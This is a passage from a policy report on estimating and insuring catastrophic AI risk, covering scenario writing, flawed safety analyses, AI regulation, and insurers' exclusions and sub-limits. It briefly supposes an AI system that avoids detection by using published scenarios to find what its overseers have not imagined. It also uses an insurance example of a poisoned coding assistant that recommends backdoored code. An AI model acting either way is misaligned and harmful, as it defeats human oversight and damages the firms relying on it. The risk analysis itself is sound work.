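A higher level isn't always worth the work. If removing a hazard costs almost nothing, level 0 is enough. If the worst case is tolerable, there is no need to estimate how likely it is. Using level 3 alone is risky because a best estimate can leave out the rare events that do most of the harm.

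Levels 4 and 5 give the same expected payoffs here because the average p is 0.002 in both, but they differ once the company gets new evidence. If p is known to be 0.002, a harmful event during a trial gives the company no reason to change its estimate or its decision. If p is either 0 or 0.1, the same event proves that p is 0.1, and the company should withhold the system.

SaferAI's results fall between these two levels. A full level 5 analysis would draw a set of probabilities, calculate the resulting distribution of yearly losses, and repeat this with other sets. Murray and colleagues mention this two-stage simulation as a possible extension. For now, each draw produces only an average loss, so the model can't be used to estimate the chance that losses in a given year will exceed, say, $5 billion.

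### Writing disasters down before they happen

Even a level 5 analysis covers only the hazards that somebody listed at level 0. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for lengthening the list. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, or from imagined to having happened, but it can't move back. Writing scenarios lets people identify some catastrophes before they happen, instead of learning about them only from the record.

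Their model is an exercise in the US federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack. One description is of a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It gives the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, the wind direction and the area over which the material spreads. The insurers then estimate what they would have to pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

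Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency estimate AI risk one scenario at a time. The agency would write a scenario, such as a terrorist using a model to design a nerve agent and leaving traces of it in subway cars. A separate group with experience in insurance would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would add the result to the estimates for known risks, publish the total and write the next scenario.

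The separation is meant to restrain the writers, who may come to find a frightening story likely after spending weeks on it. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can judge it more calmly. The paper assumes, but doesn't prove, that the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger. It shows that the process corrects exaggerated fears if this assumption holds. According to the paper, if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, a single scenario could wrongly persuade a regulator to ban a technology, especially in the early rounds.

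The paper's main result concerns an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices only a share π of the imaginable risks. If those risks have a frequency λ and an average severity ξ, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

This result is based on the assumption that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If they instead overestimate the expected loss by a factor of k, and the other analyst ignores the scenario completely, the underwriters are closer to the truth only when k is below 2. Overestimating by a factor of 2 would be a small error for a new kind of AI risk.

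Including a hazard with a badly estimated probability can still lead to a better decision than leaving it out. Suppose the known hazards in the deployment example give a p of 0.001, and a scenario the company hasn't listed adds 0.003. The true p is 0.004 and Safeguard is the best choice, but a company that hasn't thought of the scenario will choose Release. If it thinks of the scenario but overestimates its probability tenfold, it puts p at 0.031 and correctly chooses Safeguard. It would wrongly withhold the system only if it overestimated the scenario's probability more than 23-fold.

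The terrorism exercise supports only half of the proposal, because it mainly requires insurers to estimate losses. An insurer can calculate these from the policies it has sold in the affected streets, but it has no comparable source for the probability. The scenario's detail helps insurers estimate losses but makes the probability harder to estimate, because the chance of that exact bomb at that exact corner at 11 o'clock is practically zero. An underwriter has to decide which wider class of attacks the scenario represents, and two underwriters who choose different classes could give very different probabilities even if they agree about terrorism.

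Writing scenarios also doesn't show how many are still missing, but two teams working separately could get a rough idea from the overlap between their lists. If each team writes 20 scenarios and 5 appear on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives an estimate of about 80 in total (20 × 20 / 5). The method assumes that the lists are independent. Teams who have read the same novels and news reports will overlap more, so the true total is probably higher. Carpenter and colleagues' rule is to stop writing when the next scenario would cost more than it is worth, but applying the rule requires knowing the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet.

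Publishing risk scenarios creates a problem peculiar to AI, because a system that wanted to avoid detection might use them to work out what its overseers had not imagined, and do that. Human attackers could use the scenarios too. Some scenarios would therefore have to stay private, but then fewer people could check them.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A careful analysis sometimes concludes that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The full probability is

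P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

where X is the catastrophe. Suppose the analysis gives one in a million, has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and would leave a 1% risk if it were. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower estimate would barely reduce the total, as in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's aircraft example. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to 6 in a million.

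Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg also write that flaws can come from a false underlying theory, a model that leaves out something important, or a mistake in the arithmetic. Their test case was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists had ruled out disasters such as dangerous black holes. The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of an incomplete model. The designers thought that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the yield was about two and a half times what they had predicted.

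For AI, a 0.1% chance of a flaw in a safety argument looks optimistic. Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that at least one is false is 9.6%. If the risk of harm is 1% when the argument fails, the total risk is nearly 1,000 in a million.

A second analysis helps if its flaws are different from those of the first. Two independent analyses, each with a 0.1% chance of a flaw, would both be flawed in only one in a million cases, and the total risk would return to about one in a million. If 10% of flaws affect both, the total is about 2 in a million, still far below the 11 in a million from a single analysis. Two teams that use the same benchmarks and the same language model in the role of an expert would probably share more than 10% of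 their flaws.

The weak point is the 1%, which is the risk if the only available analysis is worthless and so has to come from some cruder judgement. Someone who puts 50% there can make almost any activity look unacceptable. The formula can also lower an estimate. If an analysis gives a 10% risk and has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed, the total is 8.2%. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on a very small number unless the chance of a flaw is also very small, rather than a reason for alarm in general.

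If the company's analysis gives a p of 0.001, but p would be 0.1 if the analysis were flawed, Release is the best choice only when the chance of a flaw is below 2.4%.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the major AI laws require developers to have a process for assessing risk, to describe that process and to report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to keep the probability of a catastrophe below a stated number.

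The most detailed rules come from the European Union. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, a developer must work out how its model could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe that harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria set in advance. The developer must not go ahead with the model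 if the risk is unacceptable.

The code lets developers express these estimates in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The criteria must use tiers defined by what an AI model can do, and developers may add risk estimates to them. A company could therefore use a SaferAI-style risk model to comply, but it doesn't have to.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that sets out the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It does not specify how probable the incident must be.

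European, California and New York rules all set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Under the European code, a developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Mandatory reporting should capture more of the worst events than voluntary databases do, but it doesn't measure exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred.

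Companies' frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could make existing routes to such harm easier has "High" capability and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open new routes has "Critical" capability and also needs safeguards during development. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without similar safeguards.

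Murray and colleagues object that such frameworks measure a source of risk and not the risk itself. A capability test can't show how many people would misuse a model or how much harm a safeguard prevents. It also covers one capability at a time, although two that seem tolerable separately may be dangerous together.

A developer can run a capability test in weeks, before release, without guessing how many criminals there are. The test can be enough to decide on when the best choice is the same over a wide range of risk. In the deployment example, adding the safeguard is the best choice for any p from 1/300 to 0.07, so a test that shows only that the system is capable of serious harm may be a sufficient reason to add it. The test is less helpful for deciding when to withhold the system, because that depends on how large p is.

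### Probability limits and fixed requirements

A regulator could set a limit on risk instead. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Such a limit applies to the harm people care about, leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it, and lets a regulator compare AI with other hazards. Murray and colleagues hope their models will make such limits workable for AI.

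The wide range of these estimates shows how hard such a limit would be to apply. If the limit were $1 billion a year for the ransomware scenario, the most likely estimate for the AI of late 2025 would be well under it, but the 95th percentile would be well over it. A regulator would have to specify which figure counts. A limit would also tempt developers to lower their estimates. Reducing each of the nine step probabilities by a tenth, which no reviewer could call unreasonable, would cut the total by 61%.

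Fixed requirements let regulators set a safety standard without having to agree on how likely a failure is. The regulator names a condition that the system must withstand, and inspectors check whether it does. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. However, a system can pass every test and then fail in a way the tests don't cover. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island came from a series of equipment failures and human errors that the fixed tests of the time had not been designed to catch.

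*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at five safety-critical industries and finds that all of them combine the two approaches.

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive a set list of severe accidents | Estimated frequency of core damage and radioactive release |
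| Aviation | The aircraft must climb after an engine failure | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Finance | The bank must survive set scenarios such as a deep recession | Limits on the loss at a given probability |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores that mostly ignore likelihood | Expected yearly loss in money |
| US Navy submarines | Verified proof that the hull meets its requirements | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

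Finance relies mostly on probabilities, while the Navy's submarine programme doesn't accept them as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. The cybersecurity row is the least convincing, since a severity score ranks flaws but doesn't require anyone to act on them.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both as well, and that for some harms the probability must be zero. They admit that current models can't guarantee this. Engineers can list the severe accidents a reactor might have because they designed it and understand the physics. AI developers don't fully understand the models they train, people use those models for almost anything, and a model may find ways around a rule. They therefore call for research into AI whose safety can be proved.

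Fixed requirements in other fields guarantee that one specified failure won't cause a disaster, which is a weaker standard than a zero probability of disaster. An aircraft that can climb on one engine may still lose both. AI can sometimes meet this weaker standard today if the requirement applies to the systems and procedures around the model. For example, a bank can refuse any payment above a limit, even if an AI agent requests it, and a laboratory can require two people to approve an order for dangerous materials.

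In the deployment example, a regulator could similarly make the safeguard a fixed requirement, since adding it can be justified without a precise estimate of p, and use probability estimates only to decide whether to forbid the system.

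## How insurers cover AI losses they cannot price

Insurers usually need an estimate of how likely a harmful event is, because they have to set a price before the policy begins, whereas a regulator can require a safeguard without one. When nobody can supply an estimate, insurers charge more, limit what they will pay, or refuse to sell cover.

### How a premium is built

An actuary starts with the pure premium, which is the expected loss on a policy. The insurer adds a loading for expenses, profit and the capital it holds in case claims exceed expectations:

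premium = frequency × severity + loading

In August 2026 Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), published a hypothetical example in which an insurer has sold 10,000 cyber policies to mid-sized firms. In a normal year, 2% of the firms claim for a contained problem, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. The expected loss is therefore $5,000 per policy (the pure premium), or $50 million in total. The insurer charges $15,000 per policy, which brings in $150 million a year.

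Pooling works if the claims are independent. The insurer expects 200 claims, with a standard deviation of 14, and even a once-in-200-years bad year brings only about 236 claims, costing $59 million. But if the correlation between any two policyholders' claims is 0.01, the standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 140. Selling more policies would hardly help, because the standard deviation could never fall below 70% of the expected number of claims.

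An unknown frequency also affects every policy at once. Suppose the claim rate might be 4% instead of 2%. A one-in-200 year would then cost about $113 million, so a cautious insurer must hold another $54 million. If holding that capital costs 10% a year, it adds about $540 to each premium. *Ambiguity and insurance* builds a theory of pricing on this idea, in which an insurer maximises profit subject to a survival constraint that depends on the range of estimates for the probability of ruin.

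### What insurers charge for not knowing

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) brought together surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. The actuaries priced a warranty that paid $100 for each failure among 100,000 computer components. In one version the probability of failure was known to be 1%, and in another the 1% was ambiguous. The table shows their median answers as a premium per $100 of cover, for which the expected loss is $1.

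| | Probability known | Probability ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Components fail independently | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| All components fail together or none do | $1.22 | $11.11 |

When all the components failed together, ambiguity made the premium nine times as high. It made the premium ten times as high for a probability of 1 in 1,000, but only twice as high for 1 in 10. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version.

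Part of the surcharge in the first row is reasonable even for an insurer that doesn't mind ambiguity, because an error in the rate would affect all 100,000 components. That reason doesn't apply in the second row, where the components all fail together. The insurer is then making a single bet, and only the average of the possible probabilities matters. The ninefold increase therefore reflects either a dislike of ambiguity or a suspicion that the 1% was far too low.

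Underwriters, who decide what a customer pays, gave similar answers. One question described an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. Their average answers implied a premium of $17,500 when the probability and cost were both known, $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the cost was also uncertain. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may add a surcharge without realising that the actuary has already added one. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 50%, the final price is about 3.4 times what it would be without the surcharges.

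Only 9% of the reinsurers replied, so the researchers also interviewed some. Those interviewed would probably cover a risk on which experts disagreed, but at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price when they suspected that an important fact was missing or couldn't judge the quality of the information. An insurer that can't see how a customer uses AI is in the kind of situation where these reinsurers tended to refuse.

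A later experiment found a much smaller surcharge. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Premiums were 25% to 30% higher when the probability was between 0.5% and 2% than when it was exactly 1%. But the midpoint of that range is 1.25%, which alone would justify a 25% increase. Insurers also charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes when one adviser put the probability at 0.5% and another at 2% than when both gave the whole range. This is better evidence of a surcharge for uncertainty, because the average probability is 1.25% in both cases.

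### A cap that needs no probability

Gen Re then adds an event that no insurer has in its records. Of the 10,000 policyholders, 4,000 use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody poisons its model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. Nobody can estimate the probability of this, but each policy pays at most $2 million, so the event could cost the insurer at most $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums.

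Gen Re's solution is a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one type of loss. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses that come from a shared software supplier, the maximum is

4,000 × $100,000 = $400 million

or 267% of a year's premium. This figure holds whatever the probability is.

The size of the sub-limit fits how reinsurers share losses. Many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying once losses reach about 300% of the premium the reinsurer has received. Ordinary losses take up 33%, which leaves 267% for other losses. An insurer could choose its sub-limit the same way, by dividing the remaining $400 million by the number of customers who share the supplier.

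The tighter cap depends on the insurer knowing which policyholders use which supplier. Without that information, it has to assume that all 10,000 could be affected, and the maximum loss rises to $1 billion, or 667% of premium. To get back to $400 million, it would have to cut the sub-limit to $40,000. Complete information is also hard to get, because a firm may not know which AI tools its contractors use. The cap applies to each event separately, so two poisoned tools in a year could cost the insurer twice as much.

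The insurer still needs a rough idea of the event's probability to decide whether to sell the cover. After ordinary losses, it has $100 million of premium left, before expenses. That would cover the event's expected yearly cost if its yearly probability were below 25% with the sub-limit, or below 1.25% without it. People who can't agree on whether the probability is 0.1% or 5% might still agree that it is below 25%, so a rough judgement is enough with the sub-limit.

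Gen Re is a reinsurer and pays part of its customers' losses, so it has an interest in recommending such limits. The arithmetic is still correct, and insurers already use similar wording. The industry's model clause for cyber policies counts an event as widespread if it hits a stated number of outside computer systems, five in the published text. The insurance market Lloyd's of London goes further and requires its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks.

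### What insurers exclude and what they sell

General liability policies, which most businesses buy, cover claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI from policies on products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

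More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. (CSIS is a Washington think tank. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, sponsored the paper.) Insurers might never use the exclusions they file for. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no plans to.

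Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports. A customer could therefore lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so they might not let an insurer rely on a very broad definition.

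Most cover for AI is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. The estimate is from a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover and benefits if customers doubt their existing policies.

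Stand-alone AI insurance exists, but the amounts are small. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. The limit is now up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Among specialist firms, CSIS gives the same limit for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla. AIUC requires customers to pass a safety certification with quarterly tests. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025. That year Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds.

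Insurers are cautious partly because they know little about how their customers use AI. Past losses are also a poor guide to the size of future ones, since they range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a discount to Anthropic's settlement. But the risk that many customers will have losses at once probably does more to keep coverage limits low. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that, according to Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model.

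*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a GovAI study led by AIUC, argues that coverage limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing losses from records of what agents do in their tasks. That could work for frequent, small errors, but it would help much less with a poisoned model that has not yet caused a loss.

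### Who carries the rest

The main objection to caps and exclusions is that they protect the insurer without reducing the harm. If all 4,000 firms in Gen Re's example lost $2 million, the sub-limit would leave $7.6 billion of their $8 billion in losses uninsured. They could recover little from the AI developer, because OpenAI and its competitors typically limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that paid $50,000 for the assistant and lost $2 million might get $50,000 from the developer and $100,000 from its insurer, and would bear the other $1.85 million. If the firm couldn't absorb that loss, its own customers or the state would bear some of it.

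The insurer could not have paid all 4,000 firms the full limit anyway. Suppose it and its reinsurers can raise $450 million. After paying $50 million in ordinary claims, they could pay each firm only $100,000 on average, whatever limit was written in its policy. With the sub-limit, the firms know this in advance, so they can keep reserves, use a second supplier or look for more cover. The sub-limit also prevents a failure of the assistant from bankrupting the insurer and leaving the other 6,000 policyholders without cover.

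Silent cover can be just as unreliable. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Lloyd's dealt with a similar problem in 2019 by requiring its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. CSIS recommends the same for AI, arguing that buyers who can see a gap in their cover will demand insurance that fills it.

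This reply is convincing for a sub-limit that the insurer can afford to pay and whose trigger anyone can check. It is much weaker for an exclusion like Berkley's, which pays nothing and doesn't make clear where cover ends. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that AI exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh represents insurance buyers, but the breadth of Berkley's wording supports its point. Clear limits also do little for victims who aren't party to the policy, such as a patient misdiagnosed by a clinic with no AI cover and few assets.

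The gap may be smaller than these examples suggest. CSIS cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think the concern is exaggerated. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber risk. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

### Mandatory cover and public backstops

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, but an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Weil expects insurers to charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open about their models.

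In the deployment example, the amount of cover can determine whether the company adds the safeguard. Suppose the company thinks p is 0.002 and prefers Release. An insurer puts p at 0.01, or 0.001 with the safeguard, and charges only the expected loss. If it covered the whole loss of 1000, the premium would be 10 without the safeguard and 1 with it. Release would then be worth 0 and Safeguard 6, so the company would add the safeguard. But if cover stops at 50, the premiums are only 0.5 and 0.05, and the company uses its own estimate of p for the other 950. Release is then worth 7.6 and Safeguard 6.76, so the company releases without the safeguard. To change that choice, the limit would have to exceed about $167 million, more than three times what the specialist insurers offer.

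There are other reasons to doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and did little to improve their customers' security. And if insurers refuse to cover a developer at any price, mandatory insurance becomes a ban on that developer. Weil accepts that some developers may have to slow down or change direction because they can't afford the premium, and thinks this would show the system was working. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the risk, but the surveys suggest it may mostly reflect ambiguity.

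Weil also concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer that can pay at most $1 billion loses no more than that in a $100 billion catastrophe, so its premium reflects at most 1% of the harm. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and suggests making all frontier developers share liability when any one of them causes a catastrophe.

Other proposals have the government pay for losses above what private insurers can bear. In 1993 Kunreuther and colleagues discussed a three-layer scheme for earthquakes and leaking tanks, in which the policyholder pays first, then a pool of insurers, then the government. The AIUC study sketches a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. It estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's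 *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. With a fund of $20 billion, the government would cover almost $80 billion of that.

The closest American model is the federal terrorism insurance programme. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how it shares losses. Insurers first pay a deductible based on their premiums, and above a threshold the government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends a separate federal programme for cyber losses, with a similar way to recover money and a cap on the total.

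A public backstop that is too cheap can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that state funds for leaking storage tanks charged about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have. Some of the difference may have been the insurers' surcharge for ambiguity, but some was probably a subsidy. The AIUC study raises the same concern about the terrorism programme. It suggests using public money only after a large industry fund is exhausted, which would leave developers and insurers with more to lose.

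The law would also have to define which events qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed roughly $1.4 billion of cover because the policies excluded acts of war. They did not settle until January 2024. Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe could be at least as hard, so a trigger based on the number of systems hit or the total loss would probably lead to fewer disputes. As of October 2026, Congress had not settled who is liable for harm from frontier AI, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing bills as unlikely to advance soon.
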